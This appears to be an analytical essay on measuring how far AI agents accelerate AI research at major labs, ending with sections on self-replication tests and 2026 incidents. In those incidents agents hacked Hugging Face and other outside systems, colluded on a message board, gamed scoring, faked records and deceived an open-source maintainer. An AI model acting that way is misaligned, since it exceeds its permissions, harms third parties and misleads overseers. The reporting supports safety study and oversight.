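OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy to sort its agents' output tokens by type of work. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens. This is limited evidence that people make the important decisions, because a decision takes few tokens. An agent could choose a project's direction in one paragraph and then write 10,000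 lines of code to implement it.

Researchers at OpenAI use an internal help channel to ask other teams for technical support, and they posted there less often as agents got better at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI didn't know of any other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. These counts are a simpler kind of evidence because nobody had to judge or estimate anything to produce them. They show agents replacing a specific kind of human help, but not how much faster the research went as a result.

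### How often agents finish alone

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI agent classified the outcome of each session, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

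The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without any intervention. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so the figures don't continue the September series.

| Estimated time for a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

When OpenAI calculated the September success rates, it excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The minimum sizes stop a few heavy users from driving a result, but they probably remove long tasks more often than short ones, since long tasks are rarer. Excluding uncertain outcomes could matter more. Suppose the classifier finds 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases in 100 sessions. The published success rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to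 60%. If unclear cases are mostly open-ended research, where agents do worse, the published rate is too high.

The classifier can also make mistakes. If OpenAI's estimates of human time are too long, as most estimates were in METR's transcript study, some of the tasks estimated at two to four hours would take a person only about an hour.

Success varied even more by type of work than by task length. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% result as a 75% failure rate, which overstates how often agents failed because the 75% includes tasks they completed after a person stepped in.

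The weak result on serving code doesn't fit neatly with the idea that agents do best where feedback is quick, since engineers can time such code in minutes. The result may be weak because serving code has to work with a lot of other software, so a fast program can still be unusable.

In September OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is an important part of that definition, because the November figures suggest that agents needed help with most tasks of even half a day. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

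### Google and Anthropic

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model in October 2026, Google reported no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but said that some parts of the process were becoming automated while people remained involved. The news outlet Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

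These two figures are compatible because AI can write every line of a change while an engineer tells it what to build and sends the work back twice for revision. The 88% is closer than the share of AI-written code to measuring who directed the work, but it is still coarse because one short correction seems to count as much as rewriting half the change.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered the company's announcement on 17 September. The figure was for August, when Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, on which a person still supervises and approves the work that an AI leads. Some headlines left out this technical meaning, including KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

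Even if Claude had done that 26% instantly and without supervision, the simple formula for partial automation would give a speed-up of only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. Time spent on supervision would make the speed-up smaller, while time saved on work where Claude only collaborates would make it larger. The time saved could easily have the bigger effect, because collaborative work makes up most of the research.

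| Company | Figure | Measured as a share of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% and 35% (October) | Tasks of 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 hours that researchers gave to agents | The agent finished without intervention |
| Google | About 12% (reported in October) | Code changes | No person steered or contributed |
| Anthropic | 26% (August) | Research and development work | Claude did most of the task, and a person supervised and approved it |

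These figures can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's figure would presumably be lower if it excluded every task in which someone corrected Claude partway through, and OpenAI's figure leaves out all work that researchers didn't delegate.

Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics measures whether staff understand the work. The intervention rate comes closest, but it doesn't distinguish a researcher who read the code and found a flaw from one who saw an error message and told the agent to try again. A falling intervention rate could therefore mean that agents have improved or that people have stopped checking their work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described Anthropic as at a stage where people manage agents by exception. At the next stage, Claude would start most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands would run at once. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI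 has said at what value of its metrics it would limit automation.

### Are benchmark horizons tens of times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work. He compared time horizons at 80% success, using benchmark estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR-style horizon. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

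Naam also converted the score of the strongest AI available on 1 September into a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. He argues that the internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. Like earlier critics, he attributes the gap to benchmarks' reliance on tasks that software can score, though he credits METR with trying to fix the problem.

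The success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. Suppose the two groups of tasks stand for jobs of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. METR's formula then gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to Naam's, although it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. The 50% horizon rose about 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, compared with about 3.6 months on METR's tests. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly. Naam's claim of a widening gap is therefore much stronger at 80% reliability than at 50%.

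The gap in level is large at either success rate. METR's November estimate for the best models was about a working week at a 50% success rate, roughly 18 times 2.2 hours. The dispute is mainly about the cause of the gap. Naam answers three objections in an addendum to his essay.

One objection is that some tasks are impossible. METR screens such tasks out, but nobody checks a researcher's requests in advance, and the researcher may describe a bug that doesn't exist or ask for an improvement that no one could make. Impossible requests shorten an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to one instead of four to one. If the success curve is as flat as OpenAI's October figures imply, the 80% horizon would be cut to about an eighth and the 50% horizon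 by less than half. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

Another objection is that ECI may be the wrong measure. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from a different index, and even METR's direct estimates for the strongest models are imprecise. Such errors could make a ratio of 33 considerably higher or lower.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, which Naam's analysis could miss because it uses little or no Anthropic data. He complains that Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. A lead at Anthropic would matter for predicting when the first company automates its research, but it can't explain the 33-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's models on benchmarks with OpenAI's models at work.

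The choice of tasks also makes the two horizons hard to compare, and could bias the result either way. Researchers may hand over the tasks they think agents can do. If so, the gap for research as a whole would be even larger. They may also leave out background that a test author would include, then step in to supply it. In OpenAI's figures, this counts as a failure to finish alone, though the agent might have finished alone if the request had been fuller.

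OpenAI and METR may also measure task length differently. METR times newcomers to a codebase, who took at least five times as long as maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the codebase, a task it rates at two hours might take ten hours or longer by METR's standard. This difference alone could account for a large part of the gap.

These points support a weaker claim than Naam's. Forecasters would be badly wrong about late 2026 if they took a benchmark horizon of 40 hours to mean that agents can take over week-long research jobs. But a ratio of 33 or 133 doesn't measure how much METR's tests exaggerate ability, since impossible requests and differences in human times may explain much of it.

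The comparison is also more relevant to research automation than to loss of control. An agent doing research has to work out what a colleague wants from an incomplete request, and the internal figures measure that skill. An agent pursuing its own plan wouldn't have to guess what somebody else meant, so a low success rate on vague requests is less reassuring about loss of control.

### Why the records can't show cause

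Even accurate records of agent use can't show how much agents have sped up research, because other things changed at the same time. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. That number rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew significantly. If a company doubles its chips, each researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents.

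The effects of extra chips and of agents are hard to separate afterwards, because each makes the other more useful. More chips give agents more experiments to launch and monitor, and agents keep the extra chips busy. The July pause in some of OpenAI's training also falls within the period. METR (2026) notes that working out how much progress is due to AI would require separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed. It adds that accounts of AI's contributions to research tend to favour successes, and that capability gains become visible only once a new model exists.

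OpenAI tried to get around this in its November report by surveying researchers on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. I used the Cobb–Douglas formula, with computing as two-thirds of research spending, to convert these answers into gains in output. If a team is equally productive with agents and 30% less computing, agents multiply its output by 1/0.7^(2/3), or about 1.27. The headcount answer gives 1/0.6^(1/3), or about 1.19. The question was hypothetical, and people have been bad at estimating their own speed-up. Still, a gain of 20% to 30% in research output is much smaller than the growth in agent use might suggest.

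Changes in which tasks researchers delegate affect the success rates in a similar way. Suppose agents can do 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. If routine tasks are a quarter of what researchers hand over, the overall success rate is 30%. If they become three-quarters, it rises to 50% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise in its success rate from 23% to 46% doesn't show how much the agents improved.

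The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would tend to lower success rates and hide some of the improvement. A company could separate the effect of changing tasks from the improvement in models by running each new model on a fixed sample of old requests. It would have to restore the code and data as they were at the time, and someone would have to answer the agent's questions in the researcher's place.

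Records of effort have the same limitation. OpenAI's tally of workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracks. This is close to the comparison between safety and capabilities research, one of those that Chan and colleagues want companies to make. But the tally is a proxy for where people directed their effort. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in in July. None of these shows whether agents speed up safety research as much as other research.

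## Trends in overall capability, and METR's study inside Anthropic

Agent logs record effort, and a company could double its agents' hours without getting better models any sooner. Evaluators can also check whether the improvements from one model to the next are getting larger. Any single benchmark saturates too quickly to cover several years, so evaluators combine many into a capability index.

### From many benchmarks to one score

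An average of percentages would make a poor index. Companies don't run every model on every test, and a model that skipped the hardest tests would get a flattering average. Index builders can instead use item response theory, the exam designers' method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Epoch AI used this version for an index of maths benchmarks:

*p* = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

*p* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a*, the discrimination, is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of θ, *b* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. Epoch AI then rescaled the maths index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to make it comparable with its broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

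Suppose an index covers two benchmarks, an easy one of difficulty 130 and a hard one of difficulty 150, and *a* is 0.1 for both. The formula gives these scores:

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |

A model that took only the easy benchmark and scored 73% has an ability of 140, and so does one that took only the hard benchmark and scored 27%. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test. Saturation is still a problem, because a few faulty questions can shift a strong model's score a lot. Going from 95% to 98% on the easy benchmark adds ten points, as much as going from 50% to 73%.

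### From a slope to an acceleration factor

If a company's best model gains 15 points on the index in one year and 28.5 in the next, the acceleration factor is 28.5/15, or 1.9. The second year's gain would have taken 1.9 years at the first year's pace.

An error in either slope changes the factor. If the newest model's score is three points too high, the true factor is 1.7. If the first year was unusually slow and the company's normal pace is 18 points, the factor is about 1.6. The factor also depends on which models the analyst includes and where they place the break between the old and new pace.

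These numbers are close to the real ones for Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter dprkay estimates the recent slope of METR's chart at about 29 points a year. Dividing by METR's factor of 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before the break.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Besides conducting interviews, the team reviewed internal data, including training metrics and Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

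The public part of the analysis relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. The records include the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The table gives METR's estimates of growth since October 2025, as multiples of the earlier pace.

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
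| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, well-specified tasks | About 2 |

In its overall judgement, METR compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, drawing partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

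The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data aren't enough to tell which factor is right.

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so the benchmarks would understate its progress.

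### Does every point mean the same amount?

Gregory Lewis has raised a more basic objection, that no capability index has equal steps. If a point at the top of the scale represents less progress than a point lower down, a steeper line doesn't mean faster progress.

The objection is hard to answer. Suppose three successive models, a year apart, score 110, 125 and 153.5. Relabelling the last score as 140 would keep the models in the same order but remove the acceleration. Item response theory gives the points a meaning, since in the table above every ten points multiply the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. But test results can't show whether multiplying the odds by that much takes as much research at 150 as at 130.

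Converting points into years doesn't help, because the claim that Anthropic made two years of progress in one assumes that its old pace would have continued at higher scores. Nobody observed that, since its earlier models never reached those scores. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 roughly shows how much the choice of scale can matter, and its low end means almost no acceleration.

The best reply is that a faster trend also appears on other scales. Epoch AI found one in its maths index and in METR's time horizons, which use the logarithm of human working time. It would be a coincidence if each scale stretched at about the same point. But these scales mostly measure work that software can check, so their agreement is little evidence about progress in open-ended research.

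A related worry is that developers train models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. This result fits the idea that progress sped up mainly in areas developers prioritized, but the evidence is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the acceleration began elsewhere.

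dprkay suggests that the two processes may also feed each other, as benchmark authors react to the latest models and developers react to the latest benchmarks. An index could then form straight lines whatever was happening underneath. Still, a single burst of tuning to benchmarks would raise scores once. To produce a steeper slope that lasts a year, Anthropic would have had to keep tuning harder with each model.

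### One large jump or a steeper climb

The results for Anthropic's public models alone may have a simpler explanation than a change in the underlying pace of progress. Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found growth of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, so one unusually large training run could have caused the jump.

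Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that this was a valid reading of the public data. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out, because they continue the steeper line after Mythos. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The two explanations can be combined. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's published chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Starting it ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to influence research, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. These are quick refits of a few noisy points, but they show that a jump accounts for only part of the factor of 1.9.

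The unreleased models also limit what outsiders can learn from any public index. A company can spend months using a model that no such index includes, and during that time the model helps build its successor.

### Comparing the other developers

Epoch AI published its analysis in April 2026, before METR's study inside Anthropic. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and repeatedly tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models left out of the fit. On the three measures that accelerated, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

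Several changes happened together in 2024, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation used for each answer. Coding agents were still weak then, so the index's growth had already sped up once for reasons that had little to do with AI doing the research.

That history supports another explanation of METR's result. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split ECI by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose growth roughly doubled and whose models then led the field. Anthropic's growth didn't change until late 2025, when it also doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

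This would also help explain the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. If the industry was gaining 20 points a year before October 2025 and Anthropic 15, and both now gain 28.5, the industry sped up by a factor of 1.4 and Anthropic by a factor of 1.9. Anthropic would mostly be catching up with a change other companies had already made.

Combining companies' figures can also create an acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.

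Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon described steady growth on the company's own index and no significant speed-up in research. Decrypt reported that Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and more investment by the organisation. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

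Both statements could be true. AI may be contributing a great deal while research gets harder, so the index rises at the same pace as before but would have slowed without AI. The speed-up may also have come after Google wrote its October report. But a company that reports no acceleration in a safety report can avoid adding safeguards, while an executive talking about a run of new models has reason to make them sound impressive. I would put more weight on the index because Google had to define what it was measuring, though outsiders can't check it.

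### Assigning the cause

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay wonders whether this means only that compute grew no faster than before. That would rule out compute as the cause of the steeper slope, but Mythos could still have received an unusually large share of the compute.

METR relied more on judgement to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It thinks non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has exactly doubled, this could mean that without AI, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

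The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI the staff now test far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and a third favoured a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published quotation. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

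AI still contributes to AI research mostly by helping people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers saw "signs of life". Research that speeds up in this way could stop accelerating once people are the slowest part of the process.

### What Anthropic redacted

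Anthropic's redactions include METR's case for crediting AI, according to Cotra, who did not take part in the study or see the full version. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

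That is a plausible reason, because a list of what speeds up research would be useful to a rival. But withholding some of the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

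In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The more detailed private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more. Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold is a separate question.

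METR was partly independent of Anthropic. It took no payment beyond free tokens and kept control of its methods and conclusions. However, Anthropic could decline requests, and partway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

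It is somewhat reassuring that the result surprised people who had expected less. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to see the complete report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

### What a doubled pace would require

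Suppose METR is right about both the pace and the cause. Cotra works backwards to how much AI must be speeding up the researchers:

1. Better software and more training compute both contribute to capability. If software alone doubles the overall pace, software progress must speed up by more than that, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. This matches a case in which computing supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth.
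2. Because AI may not account for all of the acceleration, Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 times for software.
3. Software progress takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the necessary gain is higher still, maybe about 10 times.

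Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because people in trials have estimated their own speed-up badly. The answer is also sensitive to the third step. If computing is two-thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, labour has to rise by the cube of the speed-up, which is 8 to 27 times. It is harder to believe that AI labour alone doubled the pace if experiments matter more.

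In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that if extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power, the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks must be wrong, though a shortage could still appear later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

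Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but has raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately. He also points out that the acceleration matters even if AI labour didn't cause it. In that case, each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, which would strengthen a different link in the feedback loop.

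## Self-replication tests and incidents of agents acting without permission

Capability trends don't show whether an agent could keep itself running without people, or whether it would act against their instructions. Evaluators test the first by splitting self-replication into steps. Incidents in 2026, in which agents acted on real computer systems without permission, provide evidence on the second.

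### RepliBench

RepliBench, the test suite built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four abilities that an agent would need to survive on its own:

- getting computing power, including the money to pay for it;
- obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- copying itself onto new computers;
- keeping its access to those computers.

The tasks are simplified versions of real steps, such as buying time on a cloud service or passing a bank's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the suite's 20 kinds of task over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models first became good at the early steps, getting computing power and money, but still struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

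An average doesn't show this unevenness, which matters because an agent has to complete every step. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. If it succeeded 90% of the time at two steps and 30% at the other two, its average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only 7% of the time.

A time horizon, by contrast, puts many unrelated tasks on one scale, so an agent can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. RepliBench also covers the payments and identity checks that METR's tasks largely leave out, though AISI warns that success on the benchmark's simplified tasks doesn't guarantee success in real settings.

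### Copying a model from start to finish

RepliBench scores each step of self-replication separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combines several steps in one test. From a single prompt, an agent had to break into a server that the researchers had made vulnerable, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

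| Model | Release | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

These models run on their developers' computers and can't access their own weights, so they copied Qwen, a model anyone can download. Smaller Qwen models copied themselves. The best of them succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse, using one graphics processor. In a further test, it spread in 2 hours 41 minutes through three more computers, on three continents in all.

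Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got into the server in every run they didn't refuse. Nearly all their failures came while moving the weights or starting the copy, so copying was the harder part, as in AISI's results. Opus 4.6 improved mostly at those later steps.

The test was also easy because each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the test shows little about whether they could survive attempts to remove them. But each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.

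These results measure ability, because the researchers told the agents to replicate. AISI has seen no model try to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The model had first been trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The tendency can therefore appear under special conditions, but this doesn't establish that it exists in ordinary use.

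Developers now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic removed it from the capability thresholds in its safety policy, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a supplied program and retrieve a secret code. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck left messages for one another on a shared internal system. They also reached the internet and, starting on 10 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

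Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out the secret codes, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had got them. They hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

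METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scoring, while OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online. Either would be reward hacking. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90% of those already established on the message board joined in. Some refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

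About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. METR saw only small trials of this, and the reasoning it read was always about fooling the scoring software, not people. Faked records would still mislead a person who relied on them.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR couldn't run the main model involved. It also had so many long transcripts to read that it gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

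OpenAI's staff had missed earlier signs. One team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, engineers repairing an outage wiped the board without realising what it meant. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI hadn't run its monitors that read agents' written reasoning on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate probably benefits from hindsight.

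OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for more of its research, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

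### Anthropic's four cases

On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, in runs that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

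- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, having concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised that it wasn't.
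- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its reasoning. It withdrew that judgement after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the exercise.

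The reruns also showed that a single transcript is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. The internal research model had stopped its attack by itself in the original run but continued in most reruns, so the original transcript alone would have made it seem more cautious than it was.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because its reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

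### An incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI had a similar incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

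This deception of real people goes further than anything in Anthropic's four cases. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI thinks the agents acted this way to complete the exercise, though it can't yet tell to what extent they mistook the real world for part of the test.

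### OpenAI's list

OpenAI began regularly publishing reports of incidents only after outsiders exposed one. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed this because it was similar to incidents it had already shared, and promised to set standards for disclosure. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the six reports OpenAI published in September under a new framework.

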